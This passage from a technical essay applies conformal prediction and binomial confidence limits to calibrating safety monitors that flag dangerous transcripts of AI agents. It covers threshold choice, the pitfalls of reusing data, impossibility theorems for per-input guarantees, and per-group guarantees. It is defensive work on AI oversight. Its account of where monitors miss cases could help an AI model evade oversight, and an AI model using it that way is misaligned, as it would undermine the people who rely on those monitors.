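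If the original monitor's true miss rate is 6%, it has a 2.6% chance of scoring all 59 cases correctly, in which case the developer installs a monitor whose miss rate exceeds the limit. In the other 97.4% of calibrations, the installed monitor flags everything and misses nothing. The guarantee holds only because the procedure nearly always replaces the original monitor with one that flags everything. Clopper and Pearson's limit estimates the original monitor's miss rate, which this procedure does not do.

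Coppola and Mazo also stress that the developer must choose the levels before seeing the calibration data, and point to a paper that chose them afterwards. They object to the reasoning, but the resulting number may still be right. If someone counts y misses by a fixed monitor and then puts k = y + 1 into the conformal formula, the result is exactly Clopper and Pearson's limit, which is valid by their argument rather than by the conformal theorem.

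### What 95% confidence means for the threshold in hand

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that 95% confidence means the chance of drawing a bad calibration set is at most 5%. It does not mean the installed threshold has a 95% probability of being good, because that threshold's true miss rate is fixed, and is either above 5% or not.

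The difference matters when developers discard some of their results. The 95% includes calibrations that nobody would deploy, such as those that produce a monitor that flags everything. In the two-score example, a developer would deploy the monitor only if it scored all 59 cases correctly. If the true miss rate is 6%, every monitor deployed this way exceeds the limit, even though the procedure meets the limit in more than 97% of all calibrations.

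A Bayesian calculation does give a probability for the miss rate of the particular monitor tested, but it needs a prior, which is a judgement of how likely different miss rates were before the test. Suppose a fixed monitor catches all 59 of 59 test cases. If every miss rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate is at most 5% is 95.4%, close to the confidence level. With four misses in 99 cases, the same prior gives a 5% chance that the miss rate is above 8.9%. The corresponding Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 9.0%.

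But other priors can give very different answers. Suppose experience suggests that nine in ten monitors of this kind miss 6% of dangerous cases and the tenth misses 2%. A monitor with a 6% miss rate catches all 59 cases with a probability of 2.6%, and a monitor with a 2% miss rate does so with a probability of 30.4%. The probability that this monitor is the better kind is then

0.1 × 0.304 / (0.1 × 0.304 + 0.9 × 0.026) ≈ 57%.

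Clopper and Pearson's method would still correctly give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Someone deciding whether to rely on the monitor may find the Bayesian figure of 57% more useful, if they trust the prior. The confidence statement has an advantage in documentation for many readers, since they don't have to agree on a prior, but the 95% is not the probability that the miss rate is below 5%.

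### Searching through many thresholds

The confidence calculation fails if the developer chooses k after looking at the results. Suppose a developer with 99 dangerous cases considers the lowest and second-lowest scores as thresholds, picks whichever gives a more convenient false-alarm rate, and reports Clopper and Pearson's limit for that choice. The limits are 3.0% with no misses and 4.7% with one. Each limit is wrong in 5% of calibrations, but at least one is wrong in 7.6%. Considering more thresholds raises this figure.

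A developer who fixes α and δ in advance can search every threshold without this problem. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) uses an upper confidence bound on the loss at each threshold. For a monitor, the method begins with the lowest threshold, which flags everything, and raises it as long as the upper bound stays below α.

No correction for the many thresholds is necessary, because the true miss rate can only rise with the threshold. Only the bound at the point where the true rate crosses α has to be correct, because the developer can end up beyond that point only if this bound is too low. That happens with probability at most δ. Hulsman shows that when the loss is an ordinary miss and the bound is binomial, the method chooses the same threshold as the tolerance-limit rule. In the running example, that threshold is the second-lowest score.

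The method also handles degrees of harm, such as the share of an agent's harmful actions that the monitor misses, but the binomial formula no longer applies directly. With Hoeffding's inequality, a 5% limit at 95% confidence requires 600 dangerous cases, even if the monitor misses no harm in any of them. Sharper inequalities require considerably fewer.

A developer who wants to choose the threshold after seeing the calibration data can use a uniform bound. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result from the 1950s, implies that with confidence 1 − δ no threshold's true miss rate exceeds its calibration miss rate by more than √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ). With 999 dangerous cases and 95% confidence, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. The developer can therefore claim a 5% limit only for thresholds with at most 11 calibration misses, whereas fixing the rule in advance would have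 allowed 38.

Some monitors have several settings, so their options don't form a single line from strict to loose. A monitor with a quick check and a slow check, like the one in Claude Code, may have a threshold for each. *Learn then Test* (2021) treats every combination of settings as a hypothesis to test. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) sets out the steps:

1. For each combination, start from the assumption that its true loss is at least α.
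2. Compute the average loss on the calibration cases.
3. Compute a p-value, an upper limit on the probability of a result this good if the assumption were true. With Hoeffding's inequality it is exp( −2n(α − average loss)² ) when the average loss is below α, and 1 otherwise.
4. Reject the assumption for as many combinations as possible, using a correction that keeps the chance of even one wrong rejection at or below δ.

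With confidence 1 − δ, every combination on the resulting list meets the limit, so the developer can pick the one with the fewest false alarms. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of combinations. For ordinary misses and exact binomial p-values, a combination that misses nothing needs 59 dangerous cases for a 5% limit if it is the only candidate, 117 if it is one of 20, and 194 if it is one of 1,000. The required number of cases therefore grows slowly with the number of combinations tried, but the correction is valid only if the developer counts all of them.

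### Reusing the same cases

Developers usually test several versions of a monitor, changing its instructions or the underlying model, and keep the best one. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the same 59 dangerous cases. Each version has a true miss rate of 6%, and the versions make unrelated mistakes. The chance that at least one of them catches all 59 cases is 41%. If the developer reports only that version, they will state in the documentation with "95% confidence" that its miss rate is below 5%, when it is actually 6%.

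The marginal guarantee also fails when someone uses the calibration data to choose between two models and then calibrates the winner on the same data. Explaining this failure is an exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Suppose two equally good versions of a monitor make unrelated mistakes, and the developer calibrates both on the same 99 transcripts and keeps the one with fewer false alarms. Because the versions are equally good, that one has fewer false alarms only because its threshold happened to land too high. Its average miss rate is about 6.2%, although each version on its own averages 5%.

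Fresh data fixes both problems. The developer needs a batch of dangerous cases for developing and choosing the monitor, separate from the calibration and test sets. A test case stops being fresh once it has influenced the monitor. If an engineer reads the transcripts that the monitor missed and rewrites its instructions to catch them, a second test on the same transcripts is weak evidence of how the monitor will perform on new ones. If fresh cases are too scarce, the developer can apply a correction like the one in *Learn then Test*, but has to choose the list of candidates before seeing the results.

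When there are only a few dozen cases, setting some aside for calibration leaves few for training, so methods that train and calibrate on the same data are appealing. Vovk (2012) left open whether full conformal prediction, which is one such method, has a calibration-conditional guarantee. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, proved that it has none without further assumptions. They proved the same for the jackknife+, which retrains the model once for each case, leaving that case out. With either method, some training algorithms satisfy the marginal guarantee even though, with a probability close to α, the training data lead to a predictor that is wrong on almost every future case.

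These algorithms are artificial. In the textbook's version of the proof, Angelopoulos and colleagues give every training case a whole number, and the remainder when the sum of these numbers is divided by n decides whether the predictor works or fails. The results also require large data sets. For α = 5%, Bian and Barber's lower limit on the chance of failure is positive only with more than about 170,000 training cases, though the textbook's version needs only a few thousand. The theorem therefore shows that the general theory can't rule out a bad fit, so anyone who needs confidence in one fitted system has to get it from a further assumption or a separate test. It doesn't show that the robot warning system of Feldman and colleagues, which uses full conformal prediction, is unreliable. In their experiments, Bian and Barber also found that miss rates can vary widely between training sets when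 small changes in the data have a large effect on the model.

One method in their study reuses data and still has a guarantee. CV+ splits the data into K groups of m cases and trains K models, each of which leaves out one group. With confidence 1 − δ, its true miss rate is at most

2α + √( 2 ln(K/δ) / m ).

This limit is 19.6% for 5,000 cases in five groups, with a 5% target and 95% confidence. Bian and Barber report that CV+ usually comes close to its target in practice. But a developer who wants to promise a 5% miss rate for one particular monitor gets a far stronger guarantee from 59 dangerous cases that were not used to build it.

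## Why no guarantee can cover every input

An input-conditional guarantee would let a company with unusual traffic rely on the stated miss rate, because no dangerous transcript could have a higher chance of being missed. Vovk proved that no useful procedure can offer this without assumptions about the data, and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved a similar result for numerical predictions. By the same argument, the developer of a monitor could keep such a promise only by flagging nearly everything.

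### What a 5% chance of missing one input means

Suppose the text of a transcript determines whether it is dangerous, and the monitor always gives the same text the same score. Once the developer sets the threshold, the monitor either catches a dangerous transcript or misses it, so its miss rate for that transcript is 0% or 100%. If an agent repeats a missed action ten times in exactly the same way, the monitor misses it every time. A miss rate of 5% describes a population of transcripts, and it can describe a single transcript only if something about the case is random.

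The monitor itself can be random, for example if it is a language model. If it misses a certain transcript in 5% of runs and the runs are independent, the developer can cut the chance of a miss to 0.25% by running it twice and flagging the transcript if either run flags it.

Identical requests can also need different labels. A request to scan a network for weaknesses is harmless if it comes from the network's owner and dangerous if it comes from an intruder, and the text may not reveal which. If 5% of requests with this exact wording come from intruders, a monitor that never flags the wording has a 5% error rate on that input but misses every request from an intruder.

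Finally, the calibration cases are drawn at random, so nobody knows before calibration what the threshold will be. A transcript with a fairly low score will fall below some of the possible thresholds and above others.

The impossibility theorems concern error rates averaged over the calibration draw and the label, and Vovk notes that his also covers randomized procedures. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, define a stricter error rate that holds both the input and the calibration data fixed, so only the label is random. If the input determines the label, this rate is always 0 or 1, and keeping it at 5% or less for every input would mean making no errors.

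Even averaged over calibration draws, the chance of a miss varies widely between dangerous transcripts. In the running example, the monitor misses a dangerous transcript at percentile u when at most four of the 99 calibration cases score lower, which has probability B(4; 99, u). This probability is 99.7% for a transcript at the 1st percentile, 44% at the 5th and 2.5% at the 10th. The average over all percentiles is 5%, as the marginal guarantee requires, but the monitor misses the lowest-scoring transcripts after almost any calibration.

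### The impossibility theorems

The theorems cover any procedure that takes n labelled cases, drawn independently from a distribution P, and a new input x, and returns a set of labels C(x). For every P and almost every x, C(x) must contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α, given that the input is x.

The conclusion concerns inputs that have probability zero individually, such as exact values of a measurement on a continuous scale. (Statisticians call an input with positive probability an atom.) Vovk proved that at almost every input that is not an atom, every possible label y satisfies

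P( y ∈ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability covers the n labelled cases. The set therefore has to contain each wrong label as reliably as the promise requires it to contain the right one. When the label is a number, the set is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. Barber and colleagues restate the result as an infinite expected length.

The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a short proof for distributions without atoms:

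1. Pick any input x and any label y, however implausible.
2. Alter P slightly. With a small probability ε, draw the pair (x, y), and otherwise draw from P as before. Call the new distribution P′.
3. Under P′, the input x has positive probability and its label is always y. The promise covers P′ too, so under P′ the set C(x) contains y with probability at least 1 − α.
4. A sample of n cases from P′ includes the added pair with probability at most nε. Without that pair, it looks just like a sample from P. Under P, the set C(x) therefore contains y with probability at least 1 − α − nε.
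5. Since ε can be as small as we like, the probability under P is at least 1 − α.

Vovk uses a variant of this proof, as do Lei and Wasserman. They keep the inputs as they are and change the labels within a region so small that the sample probably contains no points from it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the theorem rules out a procedure that gives precise answers when the distribution is well behaved and vague ones otherwise, because the theorem applies to every distribution without atoms, including the easy ones. The procedure cannot distinguish an easy distribution from one with a hidden exception by looking at n cases. Collecting more data doesn't help, because for any n the exception can have a probability ε so small that nε is negligible.

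The bound also can't be improved. A procedure that ignores the data and returns all the labels with probability 1 − α, and none otherwise, would satisfy the guarantee. No procedure that satisfies it can exclude wrong labels more often than this one does.

### The same argument for a monitor

These theorems are about prediction in general. For a monitor, flagging a transcript corresponds to including the label "dangerous" in the prediction set. Suppose a developer calibrates on 99 dangerous transcripts and promises that the chance of a miss is at most 5% for every dangerous transcript, whatever the distribution of dangerous transcripts.

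Suppose a harmless transcript, such as a request to correct the spelling in a letter, were dangerous in an imagined world and made up one in a million dangerous cases there. The promise covers that world, so the monitor there must flag the transcript with a probability of at least 95%. But a calibration set from that world contains the transcript with a probability of at most 99 in a million, and otherwise looks just like one from the real world. The monitor must therefore flag the spelling request in the real world with a probability of at least 94.99%. Making the transcript rarer in the imagined world brings this figure as close to 95% as we like.

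The same reasoning applies to any harmless transcript, so the expected false-alarm rate is at least 95%. A monitor that flagged each transcript with a 95% chance, regardless of its text, would do just as well. If the monitor uses a deterministic score and a single threshold, then in at least 95% of calibrations the threshold must be low enough to catch the lowest-scoring transcript, which means the monitor flags every transcript in those calibrations.

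A developer may reasonably assume that a spelling request could never be dangerous, but a guarantee that depends on this assumption is no longer distribution-free. A similar assumption is harder to defend for other transcripts, such as one in which an agent sends a short list of numbers to an outside address. A monitor could still happen to catch every dangerous input, but the theorem rules out proving this from a finite sample alone, for every input and every distribution, while keeping false alarms low.

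Text is not continuous, so any transcript that can occur has some positive probability, which raises a technical difficulty. The argument above avoids it because the spelling request had probability zero among the dangerous cases. If the developer also uses labelled harmless cases, the request could appear among them. With 10,000 labelled cases and a transcript that has a probability of one in a billion, this lowers the 95% by at most 0.001 percentage points. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention that Duchi and others extended the theorem to distributions in which every input is extremely rare.

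### Guarantees for every large enough group

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be practical. It requires coverage of at least 1 − α within every set of inputs with total probability at least δ. For a monitor with α = 5% and δ = 1%, every group that makes up at least 1% of dangerous transcripts would have a miss rate of at most 5%, but smaller groups could have a higher rate.

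As explained earlier, a developer can achieve this by lowering the overall miss rate, here to αδ = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%. Barber and colleagues proved that for numerical predictions and inputs without atoms, no distribution-free method does much better. Let L(1 − t) be the shortest average interval length that someone who knew the distribution could achieve with coverage 1 − t. Any method that keeps the promise has an average length of at least

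the minimum, over c from 0 to 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαδ).

The number c accounts for a trick in which the method has an even lower overall error target, cαδ, but occasionally returns an empty set by design. This shortens the average interval only slightly, because the fraction in front of L is never below 1 − α and L can only grow as c gets smaller. With α = 5% and δ = 1%, the intervals must be at least 95% as long, on average, as the shortest ones with 99.95% coverage.

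If a monitor has a deterministic score and a fixed threshold, the limit can be calculated exactly. For example, if the monitor misses 0.06% of dangerous transcripts, those misses can be grouped with enough caught transcripts to make up 1% of all dangerous transcripts. The miss rate in that group is 6%, which is above the promised 5%. The promise holds for every group of that size only if the overall miss rate is 0.05% or less.

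By the earlier formulas, a 0.05% limit requires at least 1,999 dangerous calibration cases for a marginal guarantee, and 5,990 for a calibration-conditional guarantee with 95% confidence. A limit this low also causes many more false alarms. In the earlier example with two bell curves three standard deviations apart, lowering the miss rate from 5% to 0.05% raises the false-alarm rate from 8.8% to 61%.

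The promise is this demanding because "every group" includes groups that someone could assemble from the monitor's misses. People usually care about groups whose members have something in common. Barber and colleagues therefore also studied smaller families of groups, such as all balls, each containing every input within some distance of a central one.

Even this family can be too large. If each input consists of d numerical features and the developer has n labelled cases, a guarantee for every ball with probability δ or more is as hard to meet as one for every group with probability δ or more once d reaches 2n + 1. This result applies to continuous features and a guarantee that must hold for all exchangeable data. With 99 cases, this happens at 199 features, and language models often represent a text by thousands of numbers. Useful guarantees are possible when the family is simple enough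 for the amount of data, as with a short list of groups named in advance.

Another way to weaken the promise is to exempt a small share of inputs and require a miss chance of at most 5% on, say, the other 99%. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers to prove, as an exercise, that this promise is essentially equivalent to the one for every large enough group, and so just as hard to keep.

Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, works out what a marginal guarantee implies about single inputs. If the chance of a miss averages at most α, then for any δ, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have a miss chance of at most α/δ. An overall rate of 5% implies a miss chance of at most 10% for at least half of all dangerous inputs, and at most 25% for at least four in five. For 95% of inputs the limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. To get a limit of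 5% for 99% of inputs, the overall rate must be 0.05%.

Colombo explains that the bound is consistent with the impossibility theorems because it becomes uninformative when it has to cover nearly all inputs. A tighter version uses the variance of the miss chance across inputs and helps when that variance is small. But for a deterministic monitor with a fixed threshold, every miss chance is 0% or 100%, so the variance is as large as it can be.

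### Inputs that recur exactly

The theorems make an exception for atoms, which are exact inputs that keep recurring. Vovk notes that a procedure can calibrate only on the repeats of such an input. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend this to a finite list of possible inputs, calibrating separately for each. With a 5% target, each input needs at least 19 labelled repeats before its threshold becomes useful.

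Some language-model traffic recurs word for word, such as popular questions and jailbreak prompts (texts written to get around a model's safety training) that users copy from one another. But an agent's transcript, with its file names, dates and command outputs, will hardly ever occur twice. Even when texts recur, the statistics may be unnecessary. If the text alone determines whether a case is dangerous, one labelled copy shows whether it is, and the developer can keep a list of known dangerous texts. If the danger depends on something outside the text, harmless repeats are not enough to show how often the monitor would catch the dangerous ones.

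Recurring inputs do not reduce false alarms on the rest of the traffic either. Suppose 30% of harmless traffic is texts that the developer knows to be harmless, and the other 70% is texts that never recur. A monitor that meets the guarantee for every input can let the known texts through, but it must still flag each of the others with a probability of at least 95%. Its expected false-alarm rate is therefore at least 0.7 × 95%, or 66.5%.

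### Smoothness and very large samples

Developers can also avoid the theorems' limits by assuming more about the distribution. Vovk mentions useful input-conditional procedures for data that follow a linear model with normally distributed noise, but nobody has such a model of conversations or agents' actions. Lei and Wasserman make weaker assumptions. They divide the inputs into small cells and calibrate separately in each, which guarantees coverage on average within every cell. To extend the guarantee from a cell to a single input, they assume that the distribution of labels changes only gradually across inputs and that every region of the input space receives some minimum share of the cases. These assumptions exclude the altered distributions in the impossibility proof, where the label changes abruptly in a tiny region.

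Calibrating separately in different parts of the input range works well when there are few features. Lei and Wasserman simulated 1,000 cases with one feature and a coverage target of 90%. A single calibration gave coverage above the target at low values of the feature and below it at high values. Dividing the range into ten cells and calibrating each separately gave the desired coverage throughout.

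The assumption that the probability of danger changes gradually between similar inputs is hard to defend for text. An agent might upload a report to a company's internal drive or to a public website, and the two actions may differ only in the address. A good numerical representation might place them far apart, but the developer would have to know that it did so for every such pair. The assumption also conflicts with the idea that the text determines whether an input is dangerous. If it does, the probability of danger is always 0 or 1, and it can't change gradually unless a gap separates dangerous inputs from harmless ones.

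Even if the assumption holds, the amount of data required grows very quickly with the number of features. With d features and the simplest degree of smoothness, the difference between Lei and Wasserman's prediction sets and the ideal ones shrinks in proportion to

( log n / n )^( 1/(d + 3) ).

If we ignore the logarithm, halving the difference takes 16 times as many cases with one feature, about 8,200 times as many with ten, and about 10³¹ times as many with a hundred. Lei and Wasserman proved that no method can reduce the difference at a faster rate under the same assumptions, and they say their method does not suit problems with many features.

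Their guarantee for single inputs is also asymptotic, so it holds only in the limit as the sample grows. *Flexible distribution-free conditional predictive bands using density estimators* (2019) likewise treats asymptotic coverage as an alternative to exact input-conditional coverage. This is compatible with the impossibility theorems because an asymptotic guarantee fixes the distribution first and then lets the sample grow until there is enough data to learn what happens in a small region. The theorems fix the sample size first, and some other distribution will then have an exception in a region too small to detect with a sample of that size.

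A guarantee that holds only as the sample size goes to infinity gives no miss rate for the sample a developer actually has, whether that is 99 transcripts or 9,999. Calculating that miss rate would require knowing how smooth the distribution is. The guarantee also assumes that traffic stays the same while the data accumulate, but new models, new users and attackers who choose their inputs all change it.

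Lee and Ren avoid both smoothness assumptions and limits by promising less. Their method can, for example, control an average of the miss rates in many small neighbourhoods of inputs that gives extra weight to high rates. The guarantee is exact for a finite sample, but it ensures a low miss rate only for most neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood is larger than a single input.

### Reading an average as a promise about one case

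People often treat marginal guarantees as if they applied to individuals. Jessica Hullman (2024) lists this first among the misreadings she collects from papers on medical AI in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*. Her example is a *Nature Medicine* commentary that criticizes standard AI systems for aiming at accuracy across a population although each patient is unique, and recommends conformal prediction for "personalized measures of uncertainty". Hullman answers that relaxed versions of conditional coverage exist, but that no method quantifies uncertainty in a truly personal way without assumptions.

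The mistake is easy to make because the calculation uses the patient's own data and gives different patients different results. In a reply to a reader, Hullman explains that people confuse using information about a case with having a guarantee for that case. People can make the same mistake with a safety monitor. Every transcript gets its own score, so a company that sees a low score next to a stated miss rate of 5% may wrongly conclude that this transcript had a 95% chance of being caught if it was dangerous.

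Another reader, who works with health insurance claims, describes the problem from the patient's side. A hospital may order a biopsy whenever the predicted probability of a disease exceeds 1%, and so find nearly all cases among its patients. But one patient can't tell from this whether the invasive test makes sense for them.

Vovk's experiment with a spam filter shows how far error rates for particular groups can differ from the average. He set a 5% error target, calibrated on 999 messages and tested on 1,000, and repeated this eight times with different random splits. The overall error rate averaged 5.75%, close to the target, but it was 9.1% for spam and 3.6% for ordinary email. It was also higher for messages with few dollar signs (6.7%) than for messages with many (2.9%). Vovk remarks that if a method makes errors for 10% of men and no women, both groups can object to calling its error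 rate 5%.

Hullman also warns that some critics dismiss conformal prediction for medical decisions because the guarantee in its simplest form holds only on average. They overlook versions that give separate guarantees for different classes or groups of patients.

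## Guarantees for named groups and by measured difficulty

The impossibility theorems rule out a useful guarantee for every input, but a developer can still promise something more specific than an overall average miss rate. The developer can name groups of dangerous cases in advance and guarantee a miss rate for each. The groups could be harm categories, languages or types of tool call, such as running a command or sending an email. Engineers who inspect metal parts for cracks take another approach and state how often they find a crack of a given size.

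### A separate threshold for each group

Mondrian conformal prediction divides cases into groups that don't overlap and calibrates each group separately. The developer of a monitor sorts the dangerous calibration cases by group and applies the earlier rule to each group's scores. With a 5% marginal target, the threshold for a group with 99 cases is that group's fifth-lowest score.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) shows that the earlier rank argument applies inside each group if the cases within the group are exchangeable. The guarantee again holds on average over calibrations.

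A monitor can usually identify the language or the type of tool call from the transcript and apply the matching threshold. It can't do this with harm categories, because whether the transcript is harmful has not yet been established. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow groups that depend on the label, and handle them by trying each possible label in turn. A monitor using this method flags a transcript if it reaches the threshold for any harm category. If the monitor produces only one score, the lowest threshold applies to all traffic. A monitor with a separate score for each category avoids this, but each category adds its own false alarms.

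Suppose a monitor scores cases from two equally common groups, one easy and one hard. Scores for harmless cases follow the same bell curve in both groups. Scores for dangerous cases are centred four standard deviations above the harmless average in the easy group and two above it in the hard group.

| Thresholds | Miss rate, easy group | Miss rate, hard group | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
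| One threshold, 5% missed overall | 0.1% | 9.9% | 23.7% |
| One threshold per group | 5.0% | 5.0% | 18.5% |
| The lower of the two group thresholds for everything | 0.01% | 5.0% | 36.1% |

If the groups are languages, separate thresholds halve the miss rate in the hard language and reduce false alarms overall, because the single threshold was lower than the easy language needed. But almost all the false alarms now fall on users of the hard language, where the monitor flags 36.1% of harmless transcripts, compared with 0.9% in the easy one. If the groups are harm categories and there is only one score, the last row applies.

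With a 5% target, this method flags everything in a group with fewer than 19 dangerous cases. Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that no deterministic rule can avoid this if it ignores the order of the cases and uses only that group's data. Suppose such a rule uses ten dangerous cases to set a threshold that lets some scores through. If we add an eleventh dangerous case that scores just below this threshold and shuffle all eleven, there is a 1/11 chance that the added case is the new one and the other ten set the threshold. The monitor then misses the new case, so the chance of a miss is at least 9.1%, which exceeds the 5% target.

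A developer can get around this by merging small groups, but the guarantee then covers only the merged group, and one of the original groups may have a higher miss rate.

Rounding gives groups just above the minimum size stricter thresholds than large groups. The survey groups in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* range from 32 to 355 cases. With a 5% target for misses, the average miss rate would be 3.0% for a group of 32 and 4.8% for a group of 355.

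### What twenty categories cost

A developer who wants a calibration-conditional guarantee for each group needs more data. A 5% limit with 95% confidence requires 59 dangerous cases per group, as calculated earlier, so 20 harm categories require 1,180 in total.

This gives 20 separate statements, each with 95% confidence, but not 95% confidence that all 20 are true. With 59 cases, each statement has a 4.85% chance of being wrong. If the categories have separate calibration cases and thresholds, the chance that at least one statement is wrong is about 63%.

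The correction used earlier for testing many settings allows each category a 0.25% chance of error. This raises the requirement to 117 cases per category, or 2,340 in all. Assuming the categories' errors are independent would not reduce this total.

| Limit on the miss rate | 20 statements, 95% confidence in each | 95% confidence in all 20 together |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,180 cases | 2,340 cases |
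| 1% | 5,980 cases | 11,940 cases |

The column to use depends on the claim. A company that cares about one category, and chose it before seeing any results, can rely on that category's own statement. A developer who claims that the miss rate is below 5% "in every category" needs the joint statement.

The minimum sample sizes also lead to low thresholds. In the earlier example with bell curves three standard deviations apart, demanding 95% confidence from 59 cases gave a false-alarm rate of about 19%. With 117 cases and the joint correction, the rate rises to about 27%. The developer needs more cases than the minimum to allow some calibration misses and raise the thresholds.

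Combining several kinds of group multiplies the number of dangerous cases needed. Twenty harm categories, five languages and four types of tool call make 400 combinations. A separate statement about each combination takes 23,600 dangerous cases in total, and a joint statement about all of them takes 70,400. Developers can collect cases for each combination deliberately, since its natural frequency doesn't matter, but finding 59 realistic examples of every combination may be impossible.

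### Overlapping groups and reweighted traffic

Usually nobody needs a guarantee for every combination of groups. A developer may want one for Portuguese and one for shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system), but not one for shell commands in Portuguese. Because these groups overlap, Mondrian calibration doesn't apply directly. Splitting m overlapping groups into non-overlapping cells would let it apply, but can produce as many as 2^m cells.

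Aldirawi and Guo study a simple alternative. The developer calibrates a threshold for each group on all of that group's cases, so a Portuguese transcript with a shell command counts in both groups. The monitor then flags a transcript if its score reaches the threshold of any group it belongs to. Extra flags can't increase misses, so the guarantee for each group still holds, but the monitor may flag more transcripts than necessary.

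A limit on the miss rate in each of several overlapping groups may not hold overall, even if the groups together include every case. Suppose 90% of dangerous cases belong to two groups, 5% belong only to the first, and 5% belong only to the second. If all the misses are among the cases that belong to only one group, each group can have a miss rate of 5% while the overall rate is 9.5%. Aldirawi and Guo therefore suggest adding the whole population as another group.

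Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a more flexible method, in which the threshold is a function of the input. The developer chooses d features φ₁, …, φ_d, and the threshold for input x is

g(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + … + β_dφ_d(x).

The function class consists of all functions of this form. For groups, φⱼ(x) is 1 if x belongs to group j and 0 otherwise. The threshold for a Portuguese transcript with a shell command is then the sum of a number for Portuguese, a number for shell commands and, if the whole population is also a group, a number shared by all transcripts.

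The method chooses these numbers by quantile regression, which fits a chosen percentile instead of an average. For a monitor, a dangerous case with score s and threshold g adds this penalty:

α(s − g) if s ≥ g, and (1 − α)(g − s) if s < g.

With α = 5%, missing a case by one point costs 19 times as much as catching it by one point. To decide about a new transcript, the monitor:

1. adds the transcript to the n dangerous calibration cases, as if it were dangerous too
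2. finds the numbers β₁, …, β_d that give the lowest total penalty over all n + 1 cases
3. flags the transcript if its score is at least g(x).

Raising βⱼ slightly raises the threshold for exactly the cases in group j. For every point of increase, each missed case adds 0.95 to the penalty and each caught case subtracts 0.05. Where the penalty is lowest, these changes balance, so at most 5% of the group's cases are misses. A new dangerous transcript is exchangeable with the calibration cases, so its chance of being one of the misses in its group is also at most 5%.

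The guarantee goes beyond groups. Let f be any function in the class that is never negative and is positive on average. Suppose that the calibration cases come from the original population, but that in the population of new cases, the probability of each input x is multiplied by f(x) and rescaled. Then

P_f( s(X) < g(X) ) ≤ α.

If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, this is the guarantee for that group. If f is 5 for Portuguese and 1 for other languages, the guarantee covers a company where the ratio of dangerous Portuguese transcripts to other dangerous transcripts is five times that in the calibration data. If transcript length is one of the features, it also covers traffic where the frequency of transcripts, relative to the calibration data, rises in proportion to their length. One regression covers all the reweightings in the class, but no others.

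A larger class needs more data. For continuous scores, Gibbs and colleagues show that the miss rate in a group G is at least

α − d / ( (n + 1) P(G) ).

With 20 groups and 9,999 dangerous cases, the miss rate for a group that makes up 10% of those cases is between 3% and 5%. If there are more features than cases, the regression can fit every score exactly, and the monitor flags everything. For very rich classes of functions, Gibbs and colleagues therefore penalise the complicated ones. The miss rate may then exceed α for some reweightings, but they can estimate by how much.

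*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach from groups that depend only on the input to overlapping groups that can also depend on the label, such as harm categories. It can also handle partial membership when an attribute is unknown, such as when a developer can only estimate the probability that a user is a minor.

### Group guarantees for one calibration

Gibbs and colleagues' guarantee is marginal, and their method reruns the regression for each new transcript. Duchi analyses a simpler version that fits the regression only once, on the calibration cases. The developer can inspect the resulting thresholds, and the bounds hold with stated confidence for the calibration that was carried out.

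For d groups that don't overlap, with probability at least 1 − exp(−nt²), every group G has a miss rate of at most

α + ( 4 / P(G) ) · ( √( (d/n) ln(n/d) ) + t ).

This limit is far too loose to publish. With 20 equally common groups, 10,000 dangerous cases and 95% confidence, it exceeds 100%. Reducing the added term to five percentage points would require more than a billion cases, whereas separate exact calculations need 1,180, or 2,340 for a joint statement. Duchi also proves a sharper bound that covers overlapping groups, but he doesn't give the value of one of its constants, so a developer can't use it to calculate a miss rate. It does show how quickly the error shrinks as data accumulate, and Duchi shows that no method of this kind can do much better in general if the error must be small in both directions.

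Duchi's experiment with images suggests that the method works better than the bound implies. He calibrated on 10,000 images with a 90% coverage target, then measured coverage on slices that each contained a fifth of the test images. With a single threshold, coverage varied considerably more between slices than it did with either kind of regression. The regression fitted once was about 8,000 times faster than the one refitted for each image, but its overall coverage was slightly below target. Duchi warns that this shortfall grows when there are many features relative to the amount of calibration data.

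A developer can get a usable limit on each group's miss rate by fitting the thresholds first and then testing them on fresh dangerous cases from each group. The simple correction for 20 statements remains valid when groups overlap, and one test case can count towards several groups. With 117 test cases per group, the developer could claim a 5% limit in all 20 groups only if the monitor missed none of the cases. A group with a true miss rate of 5% would pass only 0.25% of the time, so the developer would need a much lower true miss rate or more test cases.

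### Limiting the miss rate in most neighbourhoods

Lee and Ren don't require the developer to name the groups that matter. Instead, the developer specifies how to draw neighbourhoods of similar inputs at random. Let M be the miss rate in a random neighbourhood. For a chosen whole number k, their method guarantees, apart from a small error in estimating how common each neighbourhood is, that

E[ Mᵏ ] ≤ αᵏ.

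With k = 1, this limits only the average miss rate. Higher values of k put tighter limits on high miss rates, because the chance that M is at least ε is at most (α/ε)ᵏ. With a 5% target and k = 1, up to half of the neighbourhoods could have a miss rate of 10% or more, and up to one in twenty could have a miss rate of 100%. With k = 2, these limits fall to 25% and 0.25%. The probabilities are over the random draw of both the calibration cases and the neighbourhood.

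For k = 2, the method assigns two calibration cases to each random neighbourhood and counts how often both lie inside it and the monitor misses both. If the miss rate in a neighbourhood is M, the monitor misses both of two independent cases from it with probability M². The developer lowers the threshold until the rate of double misses, with a correction for the new case, is at most α², or 0.25%.

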